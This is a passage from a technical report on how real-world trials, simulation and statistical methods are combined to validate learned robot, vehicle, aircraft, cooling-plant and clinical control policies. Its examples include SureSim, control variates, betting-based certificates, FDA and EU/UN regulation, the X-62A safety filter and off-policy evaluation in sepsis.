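With n real trials alone, the average has a variance of s²/n. With n pairs and a very large number of further simulations, the estimate has a variance of 2s²(1 − r)/n, so the simulator helps only if r exceeds 0.5. At r = 0.8, 24 pairs give the same variance as 60 real trials. At r = 0.2, the tester would need 96 pairs to match 60 real trials and would do better to ignore the simulator.

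The N further simulations add a small variance, s²/N. With 60 pairs and 700 further simulations, this raises the break-even correlation from 0.5 to about 0.54.

If the real scores have standard deviation s_real and the simulated ones s_sim, the variance of the difference becomes

s_real² + s_sim² − 2r × s_real × s_sim,

and the simulator helps if r is greater than s_sim / (2 × s_real). If simulated scores vary half as much as real ones, a correlation above 0.25 is enough. If they vary twice as much, even a perfect correlation brings no benefit.

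The relevant correlation, r, is between paired simulated and real trials of a single policy. Correlations across several policies, such as those in *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation*, are not a substitute, because a simulator can rank policies well without predicting which scenes a given policy will fail in. The tester usually has to estimate r from a pilot study, and the estimate may be very uncertain. If 20 pairs give a correlation of 0.5, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.07 to 0.77.

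Choosing the narrower of the intervals from the combined method and the real trials alone would break the guarantee, because it gives the tester two chances to be wrong. Badithela and colleagues offer a hedged version that divides the permitted chance of error between the two methods. For a 90% confidence interval, it allows 7.5% for the combined method and 2.5% for the real trials alone.

### What robot arms saved in practice

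Badithela and colleagues tested SureSim on a real robot arm with two policies trained by imitation learning. They had trained the first to put a tomato on a plate and tested it on about 120 other objects, mostly toy kitchen items. The second was π0, which they had trained further to put seven kinds of object into a box. Each test used 60 pairs. The policies received partial credit for partial success, such as 0.5 for a successful grasp.

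| Test | Paired correlation | Variance of real scores | Variance of real minus simulated | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato policy on other objects | 0.72 | 0.104 | 0.054 | Over 25% |
| π0 from four starting positions | 0.59 | 0.138 | 0.090 | Over 20% |
| π0 from the three easier positions | −0.05 | 0.014 | 0.029 | None |

The paper also gives the first correlation as 0.70. In that test, simulation narrowed the 90% confidence interval from a width of 0.187 to 0.16. Since the width shrinks with the square root of the number of trials, matching this with real trials alone would have required about 82 objects instead of 60. The team tried each object from five starting positions, so the simulator saved about 110 attempts on the real arm. To use it, they had to make 3D models of their objects and match the simulated robot, cameras and lighting to the real ones.

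For π0 from four positions, the equal-variance formula would predict a saving of only 18%. The variances in the table suggest a saving of up to 35%, because the simulated scores varied only about 0.6 times as much as the real ones. This lowers the break-even correlation to about 0.3. The simulated scores varied less partly because each was averaged over 20 starting positions within a 2 cm square, which removed much of the chance variation. The researchers also used the same random seed for the policy in simulation and in the real trials. Both steps improve the match between simulated and real scores without further real trials.

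The actual savings were smaller than the variances suggest, because the intervals are valid for any number of trials and any distribution of scores. This caution widens the intervals more for a difference, which can lie anywhere from −1 to 1, than for a score between 0 and 1. More simulation would not have helped much. With π0, the first 500 additional simulations gave SureSim almost all the improvement possible, because the remaining uncertainty came from the 60 pairs.

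π0 averaged 0.98 on the real robot from the three easier positions. Its real scores hardly varied, so there was little variation for the simulator to predict, and the correction doubled the variance of the estimate. This is likely to happen often just before release, when a policy should be succeeding nearly every time. Real trials alone then give a fairly precise average, which simulation cannot make more precise.

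The experiments also depart from the assumptions by using objects from an existing library in the further simulations, rather than the paired objects. For π0 from four positions, the average simulated score was 0.820 on the paired objects and 0.772 on the library objects. If the library objects are simply harder, the estimate will be about 5 percentage points too low for the original collection, and the confidence interval does not account for this.

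Better scoring can save more real trials than simulation does, and it doesn't require a simulator. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* reports that testers need about 45% fewer real trials when they grade a robot's progress, instead of recording only success or failure, and stop as soon as they have enough evidence. In one comparison, it took 18 trials with a continuous score to establish a difference between two policies, which would have taken 80 pass-or-fail trials.

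### Control variates

SureSim subtracts the whole simulated score. The older method of control variates subtracts only a fraction β of it, chosen to make the variance as small as possible. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, applied this to robots and vehicles. With n pairs and k further simulations, the best choice of β gives a variance of

(s_real² / n) × (1 − r² × k / (k + n)).

This is never worse than using real trials alone. At r = 0.5, SureSim does only as well as real trials alone if the variances are equal, while control variates with many simulations reduce the variance by 25%. If r is close to zero, so is β, and the method makes almost no use of the simulator.

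The formula assumes the tester knows the variances and the correlation, but the tester has to estimate them from the same few pairs. If the estimated variance is too low, the confidence interval will be too narrow. Badithela and colleagues checked this by treating one simulator setting as reality and estimating the true average score from 400 other runs. The control-variate intervals contained the true value less often than they should have, and adding simulations could make this worse. The result is slightly uncertain because 400 runs do not determine the true average exactly, but the theory predicts the same problem. For a decision about release, a somewhat wider interval is preferable if it contains the true value as often as stated.

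The largest reductions in real-world testing so far come from driving. Luo and colleagues compared 138 real drives through intersections with simulations reconstructed from recordings of those drives, and added 781 further simulations. For the distance to the nearest vehicle, real and simulated results had a correlation of 0.995, and using the simulations cut the variance of the estimate by 82.9%. Real data alone would have required 807 drives for the same precision. A correlation this high is easier to reach when the simulator rebuilds a recorded scene, since the positions of the other cars largely determine that distance. The result is therefore weak evidence of how closely simulation would match reality in scenes that nobody has recorded.

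The third experiment is the most relevant here because it tested an RL policy trained in simulation. A four-legged robot followed speed commands for two seconds at a time and was scored on its average error. Across 200 pairs, the correlation between simulated and real errors was only 0.07, and 400 further simulations reduced the variance by just 0.3%.

The researchers then used 50 of the pairs to train a small network that predicts the real error from the simulated error and the command. This raised the correlation to 0.62. By their formula, 145 pairs would then be as good as 200 real trials, which they describe as 38% more real tests. But training the network took another 50 pairs, so the method saved only about 5 trials in 200. It would save more if the tester could train the network on data left over from earlier policies.

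Researchers have also begun to use control variates during training. In *Simulation-aided Reinforcement Learning with Control Variates* (2026), the simulator starts from each recorded real state, repeats the real action and predicts the next state. The learning algorithm uses these predictions to reduce the noise in its estimates of how good each action is. Each pair of real and simulated data covers a single step instead of a whole episode, so simulation errors have less time to build up.

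### Methods that do not need pairs

Matched pairs can be hard to arrange. To pair trials of a block-stacking robot, for example, a tester has to know exactly where each block was on the real table. In 2026, researchers proposed several workarounds.

*X4Val* (Luo, Watson and colleagues, 2026) trains a network to predict a policy's score from the scene and, where available, extra measurements that are easy to collect, such as the results of a simpler test. The training data can come from simulators, older policies or other sources. The tester applies the network to many scenes from the intended setting, averages the predictions and corrects that average with real results, much as in SureSim. The corrected estimate is right on average even if the network predicts poorly.

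The first driving test estimated how well a planning policy developed in the United States would do in Germany. Using earlier American results and 86,848 unscored German scenes reduced the variance of the estimate by 15–20%. The second test had 200 results for a new policy and 1,000 for each of five earlier versions. The variance fell by 38.4%, so the estimate was about as precise as one from 325 results for the new policy alone. No car drove under the policy's control in either test. The first measured how far planned paths were from recorded ones, and the second used a detailed simulation in place of reality. The block-stacking test used a real robot arm, and 5,000 simulated attempts consistently improved an estimate based on 100 real ones. The confidence intervals rely on a large-sample approximation, so they offer no firm guarantee for a few dozen trials.

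Chen and Weng (2026), in *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates*, provide a guarantee that holds for any number of trials and any simulator. To test the claim that a policy succeeds half the time, they imagine a gambler who starts with one unit of wealth and bets against the claim before each real trial. With a stake of λ, the trial multiplies the gambler's wealth by

1 + λ(y − 0.5),

where y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. If the claim is true, the wealth does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. If it does reach 20, the tester can reject the claim with 95% confidence. The tester repeats this calculation for every possible success rate, and the rates that survive form the confidence interval.

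The simulators only help to choose the stake. If they predict a success rate of 75%, the best stake against the claim of 50% is 1. Each success then multiplies the wealth by 1.5, and eight in a row are enough to reject the claim. If they predict 90%, the best stake is 1.6, each success multiplies the wealth by 1.8, and six in a row are enough, but a failure removes 80% of the wealth instead of half. Bad simulators lead to bad bets and a wider interval, but the interval remains valid because only real results change the wealth. The tester can also check the interval after every trial and stop once it is narrow enough.

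Chen and Weng report intervals 52% narrower on average than those of existing methods, or 32% narrower with up to 30 real trials. They did not include SureSim in this comparison because most of their data had no matching simulator. In two of the three tests on physical robots, the "simulators" were probability distributions with various averages and spreads and contained no model of the robot, so much of the gain in those tests must have come from better betting. In the third test, which measured how accurately a humanoid robot followed commands, three versions of a physics simulation did about as well as much larger collections of such distributions and narrowed the interval faster at the start.

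An earlier paper from the same group, *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation* (Mahboob, Chen and Weng, 2026), used bets to give some real trials more weight than others in the average. The weighted average improves on an ordinary one only if the weights reduce the variance by more than the square of the bias they introduce.

### Rare failures and the effects of interventions

All these methods estimate averages, so they are of little use for very rare failures. If a policy fails once in 1,000 episodes, there is a 94% chance that 60 real trials will include no failure. Every real result would then be the same, so the tester could not estimate how well the simulator predicts failures. The 3/p rule still applies, so bounding the failure rate at one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 real episodes without a failure. In *Sim2Val*, Luo and colleagues describe their method as only one part of validation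 and list rare, severe outcomes as a separate task.

The same calculation could, however, estimate the real effect of an intervention. Each score would be the difference between an episode with the change and one without it, such as a robot's progress with and without a push. These differences are noisier than single scores, so the correlation would probably be lower and the saving in real-world tests smaller. Even without any saving, the pairs of simulated and real scores would show how far the simulated effect is from the real one, a comparison that is missing for RL policies.

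### Insulin controllers: simulation in place of animals

The clearest case of a regulator accepting simulation instead of experiments concerns type 1 diabetes. An artificial pancreas uses glucose sensor readings to set how much insulin a pump delivers. Too much insulin can cause dangerously low blood glucose, so developers need evidence of safety before trying a new controller on patients.

In 2008, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepted the UVA/Padova simulator, from the universities of Virginia and Padova, as a substitute for animal trials of insulin pump controllers. Kovatchev, Breton and colleagues describe it in *In Silico Preclinical Trials* (2009). The simulator has 300 virtual patients: 100 adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children. Their characteristics come from data on real people and cover the range of variation among patients. The simulator also reproduces the errors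 of particular glucose sensors and the small separate doses that pumps deliver.

A 2013 update improved the simulator's model of low blood glucose. In *The University of Virginia/Padova Type 1 Diabetes Simulator Matches the Glucose Traces of a Clinical Trial* (2014), the developers, Visentin, Dalla Man and colleagues, then compared simulated glucose levels with 96 recordings made after meals in 24 patients.

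The FDA's decision let the simulator replace animal trials, but a controller that does well in it still has to go through human trials. The decision also covers only one narrow use, where the simulator just had to be a better substitute for a person than an animal with a different metabolism. Passing in the simulator is also weaker evidence for an RL controller that trained in the same simulator, because it may exploit the simulator's errors.

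In November 2023, the FDA published nonbinding guidance for medical devices in general, *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions*. The FDA asks manufacturers to state the question the model will help answer and exactly how they will use the model. They then assess the risk of relying on it, which depends on how much the model influences the decision and how serious a wrong decision would be. If a simulation alone determined whether an insulin controller was ready for patients, both factors would be high, and the manufacturer would need strong evidence that the simulation was credible.

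That evidence can come from bench tests, from measurements in people or animals, or from comparing a virtual population with a real one. The guidance distinguishes validation from calibration, so matching the data used to calibrate a model counts for less than correctly predicting new data. It covers models based on physics or physiology but not standalone machine-learning models. A simulator that is a trained neural network would therefore need a different justification.

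### Automated vehicles: simulation alongside real tests

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) governs the approval of automated driving systems in fully automated vehicles, such as shuttles in a fixed area or lorries on a fixed route. Manufacturers may use virtual tests if they show that their simulation tools are credible. The approval authority considers what the tools can do, how accurately they reproduce real data, whether the data and algorithms are sound, what training users need, and whether the tools suit the vehicle and its operating conditions.

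The regulation defines validation as determining how accurately a model represents the real world for its intended use, so a model may be valid for braking on dry roads but not on ice. The assessment defines the range of uses for the tools, and results from outside that range do not count towards approval. Manufacturers must document how they validated each model and what level of agreement they accepted. They must also keep every version of the tools that produced results for approval and be able to trace each result to a version. Otherwise, a validation of last year's simulator might be used to support results from this year's.

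However credible the simulator is, the vehicle must still pass physical tests relevant to where it will operate. For example, it must avoid a pedestrian target crossing at 5 km/h and a cyclist target crossing at 15 km/h, and must not hit a vehicle in front that brakes to a standstill at 6 m/s² or more. In another test, the vehicle ahead swerves, revealing a stationary obstacle. For conditions that this test leaves out, the manufacturer must convince the authority by other means that the vehicle remains under control. Simulation is most useful here, because it can cover many more speeds, distances and angles than a test track.

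An amendment of March 2026, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), removed the yearly limit of 1,500 registrations per vehicle type for automated valet parking. It also added physical test scenarios for parking areas, such as an obstacle just beyond the bottom of a ramp, but left the rules on simulation unchanged.

In June 2026, the UN forum adopted two regulations on automated driving systems, which the FIA, the international motoring federation, calls a beginning, not a definitive validation of the technology (*First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, 2026). One is UN Regulation No. 185, which covers cars, buses, lorries and some light four-wheeled vehicles (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). The other is a global technical regulation, which countries have to write into their own law. The tests required of manufacturers, including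 simulations, must be credible, according to S&P Global's *UN forum adopts global safety framework for automated driving systems*.

The effective date of Regulation No. 185 is less clear. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* put it at about a month after adoption. But the treaty behind UN regulations normally gives governments six months to object, which would make early 2027 more likely.

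The UN rules for driver assistance systems, in which a human driver remains responsible, specify physical tests and set out principles for judging whether virtual tests are credible. None of these vehicle rules uses SureSim's approach, in which a high enough correlation between simulated and real results would let a manufacturer skip a given number of real trials. Simulation mainly adds evidence about situations that physical tests do not cover.

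## How can controlled interventions be made on real systems?

Engineers can confirm that a cause found in simulation also operates on the real machine only by making the same change there. They could not repeat a search of ten million episodes on hardware, but they can test one suspected cause in a few hundred trials. They already make such changes to robot arms, cooling plants and fighter jets controlled by learned policies.

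### When is a real experiment feasible?

A controlled intervention on a real system requires a limit on the harm it can cause, a backup that can take over, trials that start in nearly the same way, and the freedom to choose at random which trials get the intervention.

The limit on harm has to hold even if the policy reacts badly. On the muscular table-tennis arm, Büchler and colleagues chose the permitted air pressures so that one muscle of each pair is almost fully stretched when the joint nears the end of its range. That muscle then stops the joint, whatever command the policy sends.

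A backup has to act before the failure is complete. A racket swung by a robot arm at 12 metres per second travels 3 metres in the quarter of a second a person needs to react, so an operator with an emergency stop cannot protect anyone standing beside the arm. A pilot thousands of feet above the ground has much longer to take over from an AI agent.

The starting conditions don't have to be identical. Small differences in the ball's flight make the result noisier, but they don't bias it if the tester randomly chooses which trials to alter. A tester who ran all the normal trials in the morning and all the altered ones in the afternoon could mistake the effect of warmer muscles for the effect of the intervention. Assigning the intervention by coin toss, before each trial or within each pair of trials, prevents this.

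### Adding test signals to commands

Engineers have long added small random signals to a machine's commands to measure how it responds, a practice known as system identification. Suppose that at every step the tester adds either +a or −a to a command, at random, and that the next measurement is

yₜ₊₁ = g × dₜ + everything else,

where dₜ is the added amount and g is the response the tester wants to know. Everything else is unrelated to dₜ, so it averages out, and the estimate of g is the average of dₜ × yₜ₊₁ divided by a². Its standard error is σ / (a√n), where σ is the standard deviation of everything else and n is the number of steps.

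A test can therefore detect a signal much smaller than the normal variation. If a × g is a tenth of σ, the estimate reaches four times its standard error after 1,600 steps. The table-tennis arm receives a command every 10 milliseconds, so 1,600 steps take 16 seconds. A real test would take longer because consecutive measurements resemble each other. It would also measure only how a joint responds to a pressure command, not whether the arm returns the ball over the net.

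Without such signals, a model can fail to learn how a system's settings affect it. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes this problem at two plants that chill water for large buildings. The researchers had no accurate simulator, so they trained neural networks on the plants' records to predict energy use from 50 measurements and 12 settings. The existing controller followed fixed rules and had kept many settings constant, so the networks often predicted well without using the settings. Such a network is useless to an RL controller that chooses settings by their predicted effect.

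The new controller varied its own commands. Every five minutes it sampled 100,000 permitted combinations of settings and discarded those likely to break a limit. It usually chose the one with the lowest predicted energy use, after allowing for uncertainty, but occasionally drew one at random, favouring combinations whose effects were uncertain. The team came to prefer this controller's data to the older records, but it was slow to collect. At that rate, 1,600 steps take five and a half days.

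### Pushes and payloads

To test how a policy responds to a collision or a heavy load, the tester has to push the machine or attach a weight to it, because random signals in the commands cannot test this. Attaching a weight is easier than pushing, because a weight bolted to the arm is the same in every trial and the tester can add or remove it in random order.

Pushes are harder to repeat. Shi and colleagues left them out of their tests on a real four-legged robot because they could control the forces only in simulation. A swinging weight would give some of that control. A 5 kg weight released 20 cm above its lowest point reaches about 2 metres per second, and if it stops dead on impact, it delivers about 10 newton-seconds. A 100-newton push, the limit in their simple simulated test, delivers the same amount in a tenth of a second. The tester can then simulate the same swinging weight hitting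 the simulated robot and compare how often each robot falls, using a harness to catch the real one.

### Real machines in simulated surroundings

If the dangerous or inconvenient part of an experiment is outside the machine, the tester can simulate only that part. A real car can drive on an empty track while its computer receives the positions of virtual traffic. The table-tennis arm trained on recorded ball flights in much the same way, so Büchler and colleagues had to calculate only what happened once the racket touched the ball. They took the rebound from

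v_out − v_racket = ε × (v_racket − v_in),

where all the speeds are measured at right angles to the racket and ε says how bouncy the racket is. If a ball arrives at 5 metres per second, the racket meets it at 3, and ε is 0.8, the ball leaves at 3 + 0.8 × 8 = 9.4 metres per second.

In a second training run of about 14 hours, the arm learned to smash the ball instead of just returning it. Of 128 real balls, the smashing policy hit 77% and got only 29% onto the other side of the table. The first policy had hit 96% of its real balls. Faster strokes leave less room for error, and the rebound formula ignores spin, which may also have contributed to the poorer results.

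Such a rig is even more useful for probing than for training, because the tester can send the same ball twice, once with a shift and once without. Apart from the shift, only the arm varies between the two strokes. The recordings also contain the real camera system's errors. Schneider and colleagues reused this idea when training policies entirely in simulation, so that the policies would learn to cope with those errors.

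The rig's virtual objects exert no force. A virtual ball does not jolt the racket, and a virtual lorry does not buffet the car behind it with air. A shift that matters only through such forces will appear harmless.

### Switching controllers in a running plant

Operators can experiment on a cooling plant without shutting it down by switching between two controllers and comparing energy use. Luo and colleagues alternated daily between the RL controller and the rule-based one for three months at each site. They discarded the first two hours after each switch because the plant was still responding to the previous controller. They then compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling demand, and averaged the differences, weighting each set of conditions by how long the plant spent in it.

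The RL controller used about 9% less energy at a university and 13% less at a complex with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. It stayed within the operating limits about as often as the old controller. The savings were larger in cool weather and at low demand, so a summer trial would probably have shown smaller savings. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) counts this as evidence from two live experiments, not a broad rollout.

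The comparison is good, but strict alternation is weaker than randomisation. Every day under the RL controller followed a day under the old one. If a building's walls store heat or cold for longer than two hours, each controller was affected by what the other had stored there the day before. Tossing a coin each day to choose the controller would have put some RL days after other RL days, which would have let the team measure this carry-over.

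The RL controller also changed during the trial. It retrained every night on the latest data, and engineers fixed its software along the way, so the savings came from a series of policies. A tester who wants to know what drives one policy has to freeze it, and testing in a plant like this is slow. Luo and colleagues could not test which parts of their own system had helped, because each separate comparison would have taken weeks or months.

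### Flight tests with a safety pilot

The X-62A is an F-16 fighter jet that the US Air Force modified so that software can fly it and a pilot on board can switch the software off. It lets engineers test learned agents in conditions where a mistake could be fatal. According to *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), teams first run their agents in pure simulation, then in a simulation connected to real hardware, and only then in flight. The test plan for another neural-network controller, in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022), also required simulating every scenario before the flight. It set minimum and maximum altitudes, which left the safety pilot room to recover.

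Machine-learning agents first flew the jet in December 2022. *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023), from the US defence research agency DARPA, reports that the testers varied the starting conditions and used simulated opponents. They met no major problems but found differences from the simulated results. The 412th Test Wing's *DoD artificial intelligence agents successfully pilot fighter jet* reports 12 flights. Engineers could swap one agent for another within minutes, and pilots sometimes flew both within hours. This makes the agents easier to compare, because the aircraft and the weather hardly change in between.

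The testers increased the risk gradually. Kohler (2024) recounts in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* that they began with defensive manoeuvres and ended with nose-to-nose encounters against a crewed F-16, in which the jets came within 2,000 feet of each other. The safety pilots never had to switch off the AI during these dogfights. But the team changed over 100,000 lines of flight-critical software across 21 flights, so this record does not measure the reliability of any single version.

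There have also been few flights. *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (D'Urso, 2026) reports 27 autonomous interceptions in eight flights in April 2026. Even if every attempt succeeded, the failure rate could still be as high as about 11% by the 3/p rule. More aircraft should help, and DARPA (2026) has begun flying AI agents on standard F-16s with a kit that lets the pilot switch between human and AI control.

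### How many real trials does one hypothesis need?

Suppose that in simulation one kind of shift to the actions lowers a policy's success rate from 90% to 80%, and a tester wants to know whether it does the same on the real machine. Let p₁ and p₂ be the two success rates. The number of trials needed in each condition is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

The 1.96 corresponds to testing at the 5% level, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the effect. Here n = 7.84 × 0.25 / 0.01 = 196 trials per condition, or 392 in total.

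Each additional hypothesis requires another set of trials and stronger evidence, because a tester who tries many shifts will find some apparent effects by chance. The table divides the 5% by the number of shifts. It assumes that all shifts share one group of normal trials, that the same two success rates apply to each shift, and that each trial takes two minutes.

| Shifts tested | Trials per condition | Total trials | Time |
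|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 196 | 392 | 13 hours |
| 2 | 238 | 714 | 24 hours |
| 20 | 373 | 7,833 | 261 hours |

Testers should therefore use simulation to choose the one or two shifts worth trying, and allow for the real effect being smaller than the simulated one. If the real rate falls only to 85%, 196 trials per condition give about a 32% chance of detecting the drop, and an 80% chance would require 683 trials per condition. If the smaller experiment detects no drop, that is evidence against a 10-point drop, but a 5-point drop remains quite possible.

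Testing is much faster on the table-tennis rig, where 392 strokes take about 22 minutes at 3.3 seconds each. The tester can save more time by sending each recorded ball twice, once with the shift and once without. If the outcomes within a pair have a correlation of 0.5, the tester needs about 102 pairs, which take 11 minutes.

### A cheaper question: what do the actions affect?

Before asking how a shift changes success, a tester may want to know which measurements the agent's actions influence. *Discovering What You Can Control* (Liu, Cheng and Bogdan, 2026) proposes a method for this called interventional boundary discovery. It runs before training, so it needs no finished policy.

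The method records 80 episodes under a simple test controller that moves the machine back and forth, and another 80 in which every action is random. For each measurement, it calculates the average change over 1, 5 and 10 steps and tests whether the two sets of episodes differ, correcting for the number of tests. A measurement that the actions cannot influence should behave the same way in both sets, even if it is usually correlated with the actions because of a common cause.

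In one experiment, a hidden process influenced both the test controller's actions and 12 irrelevant measurements. A method that relied only on statistical association selected an average of 8.5 of the 12. It scored 0.40 for accuracy, where 1 is perfect, while the randomised method scored 0.95. Excluding irrelevant measurements can greatly improve an agent's performance. In a task where a simulated arm has to reach a target, an agent scored 12 when it received 50 irrelevant measurements along with the 6 real ones, and 929 when it used only the measurements the randomised method had selected.

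The whole procedure takes 160 episodes of 200 steps each, or 32,000 steps. At an assumed 20 steps per second, that is 27 minutes on a real machine, and resets of 10 seconds each would double it. The procedure needs few steps because replacing every action has a large effect and each episode provides data on all the measurements at once. But Liu and colleagues tested it only in simulation, and they note that hardware would need a procedure for exploring safely. Fully random commands could wreck a motor-driven arm, though they would suit the muscular one.

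### When a safety filter changes the shift

On most real machines, software checks each command before the motors receive it. These checks protect the machine, but they can also make the shift that reaches the motors smaller than the one the tester chose. The cooling plants had such checks, which could alter the RL controller's commands.

Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe such a filter for the X-62A. It continually predicts what would happen if the aircraft began a backup manoeuvre now, in this case a level 180-degree turn. From this it calculates a safety margin h and sends the aircraft

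(1 − λ) × requested command + λ × backup command, with λ = e^(−β × max(0, h)).

λ is close to 0 far from any limit, so the request passes through, and it reaches 1 at the limit, where the backup takes over completely. The constant β sets how early the filter begins to act. In five flights in September 2024, a human pilot tried to break limits on altitude, position and g-force, and the filter passed all 14 tests.

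If a tester adds a shift d to the request, the aircraft receives only (1 − λ) × d at that moment, or 60% of the shift when λ is 0.4. The aircraft's response also differs a little from the filtered command. Singletary and colleagues plotted the requested, filtered and measured g-forces separately, and the measured values lagged behind the command and overshot the limits by fractions of a g. A tester should keep the same three records. A filter that smooths commands over time spreads each shift across several later steps, so the records have to cover those steps too. Büchler and colleagues point out that the state of such a filter also becomes part of the system that the policy controls, usually without the policy observing it.

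Discarding the trials in which the filter reduced the shift can make the shift appear to have an effect when it has none. Suppose that half of all balls are easy and half are hard, and that the arm returns 95% of the easy ones and 65% of the hard ones, with or without the shift. Hard balls require strong commands, so the filter clips the shift on every hard ball and on no easy one. The unclipped trials then contain only easy balls and have a success rate of 95%, while the normal trials contain both kinds and have a rate of 80%. The tester would wrongly conclude that the shift raises success by 15 percentage points.

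The tester can avoid this problem by comparing all the trials assigned to the shift with all those assigned to no shift, including trials in which the filter or a safety pilot intervened. In the example, both groups succeed 80% of the time. This comparison measures the effect of requesting the shift on a machine with its filter active. To estimate the effect of the shift itself, the tester can divide the measured effect by the average share of the shift that reaches the motors. If assignment lowers success by 6 percentage points and the motors receive 60% of the shift on average, the full shift would lower success by about 10 points. This assumes that the effect is proportional to the size of the shift and that assignment affects success only through the executed commands.

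Keeping the shifts small avoids most clipping, but it limits what the tester can learn. If the effect is proportional to the shift, halving the shift requires about four times as many trials. Many effects are not proportional. Suppose the success rate is 0.9 − 10d², where d is the size of the shift. A shift of 0.2 lowers success from 90% to 50%, but a shift of 0.05 lowers it by only 2.5 points, which takes about 2,500 trials per condition to detect. A tester who ran a few hundred would probably miss the drop and might wrongly conclude that the policy tolerates such shifts of any size.

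### When nobody may intervene

In much of medicine, a random change to a policy's decisions would be unacceptable. Researchers instead try to calculate from existing records how a new policy would have performed, which they call off-policy evaluation. One standard method gives each recorded episode a weight:

estimated return = average of Y × Πₜ [ π_new(aₜ | hₜ) / π_old(aₜ | hₜ) ].

Here Y is the return of the episode, hₜ is the recorded history up to decision t, and the fraction compares how likely the new and old policies were to take the recorded action. Π means multiplying the fractions for all the decisions together. Episodes therefore count for more when the old policy acted as the new one would have.

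Few patient records may match the new policy. If doctors give a drug at half of all decisions and the new policy is to always give it, only one patient in 1,024 will match the policy over ten decisions. A database of 14,000 patients would then contain about 14 useful records.

A larger database solves that problem but not hidden confounding. The formula assumes that the old decisions depended only on the record and chance. Suppose a drug has no effect, and half of the patients with a certain record are much sicker than the record shows. Doctors can see this and give the drug to 80% of the sicker patients and 20% of the others. If 50% of the sicker patients die and 10% of the others, mortality is 42% with the drug and 18% without it. A policy of never giving the drug would appear to cut mortality from 30% to 18%, but mortality would stay at 30%.

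*Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues, 2020) shows that the possible bias can grow exponentially with the number of decisions. If hidden information could throw off each fraction by 10%, the combined weight after 18 decisions could be wrong by a factor of 1.1¹⁸, or about 5.6. But if the hidden information affects only one decision, such as whether to start antibiotics when a patient arrives, researchers can calculate useful limits on how wrong the estimate could be.

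These methods have been tested mainly on sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and their use there has long been disputed. In 2018, Komorowski and colleagues presented the AI Clinician, an RL policy trained on intensive-care records to recommend treatment. *How Consistent are Clinicians?* (2024) recounts a 2019 criticism that this kind of learning may recommend dangerous treatments for the sickest patients. These patients are so ill that the usual treatments consistently have poor results. Rare treatments have few records, so some look good by luck, and an algorithm that picks the highest estimate tends to pick one of these. If 25 treatments were equally good and each estimate had a standard error of 10 points, the best-looking one would appear about 20 points better than it was.

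*Severity-stratified vasopressor-escalation strategies in septic shock*, a recent analysis, shows how large this error can be. Researchers learned a rule for choosing among three drug strategies. When they evaluated it on the patients they had learned it from, the estimated mortality was 27.9%, compared with 47.3% under the doctors' actual decisions. For patients they had left out of the learning, the estimate rose to 37.9%. Using just one of the three strategies for every patient did about as well, at 37.0%.

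Testing on separate patients removes that error but leaves the confounding. *Confounding-Robust Fitted-Q-Iteration under Observed Markovian Marginals* (2023) says that doctors in the sepsis database probably used unrecorded information. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) describes an experiment that shows the effect of such missing information, in which researchers used a sepsis simulator and hid the patients' glucose levels and diabetes while learning a policy. Off-policy evaluation rated the policy too highly, and the policy performed poorly when they ran it in the simulator, a check they could not have made with real patients.

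*Smart Imitator* estimates mortality at 11.9% under its best policy, compared with 21.4% under the doctors. The effective sample size is 860 for that policy and 37,915 for the doctors. An ordinary mortality rate near 12%, measured in 860 patients, would have a standard error of about 1.1 percentage points, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap, and confounding is a more serious possibility.

Researchers can at least calculate how strong confounding would have to be to explain away an estimated benefit. *ABC'S of AI* discusses a 2025 study of when to start the drug vasopressin, which covered more than 14,000 patients. The study estimated that following its RL model would multiply the odds of death by 0.81. For a common outcome, this odds ratio corresponds to a risk ratio of about √0.81 = 0.9, or R = 1.11 when inverted. The E-value, the usual measure of sensitivity to confounding, is then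 R + √(R(R − 1)) = 1.46. An unrecorded factor could therefore explain the whole benefit if it were linked to both the treatment and survival by risk ratios of 1.46 each, and a factor that strong is easy to imagine in intensive care.

Off-policy evaluation is more reliable when a machine made the old decisions. A tester can record everything the controller observed, so no hidden information can have influenced its choices, unless people sometimes overrode it for reasons they did not write down. The usual problem is then that the decisions vary too little, as with the cooling plant whose old controller kept many settings the same. A controller can provide the variety while it works by adding small random changes to its commands and recording the probability of each.
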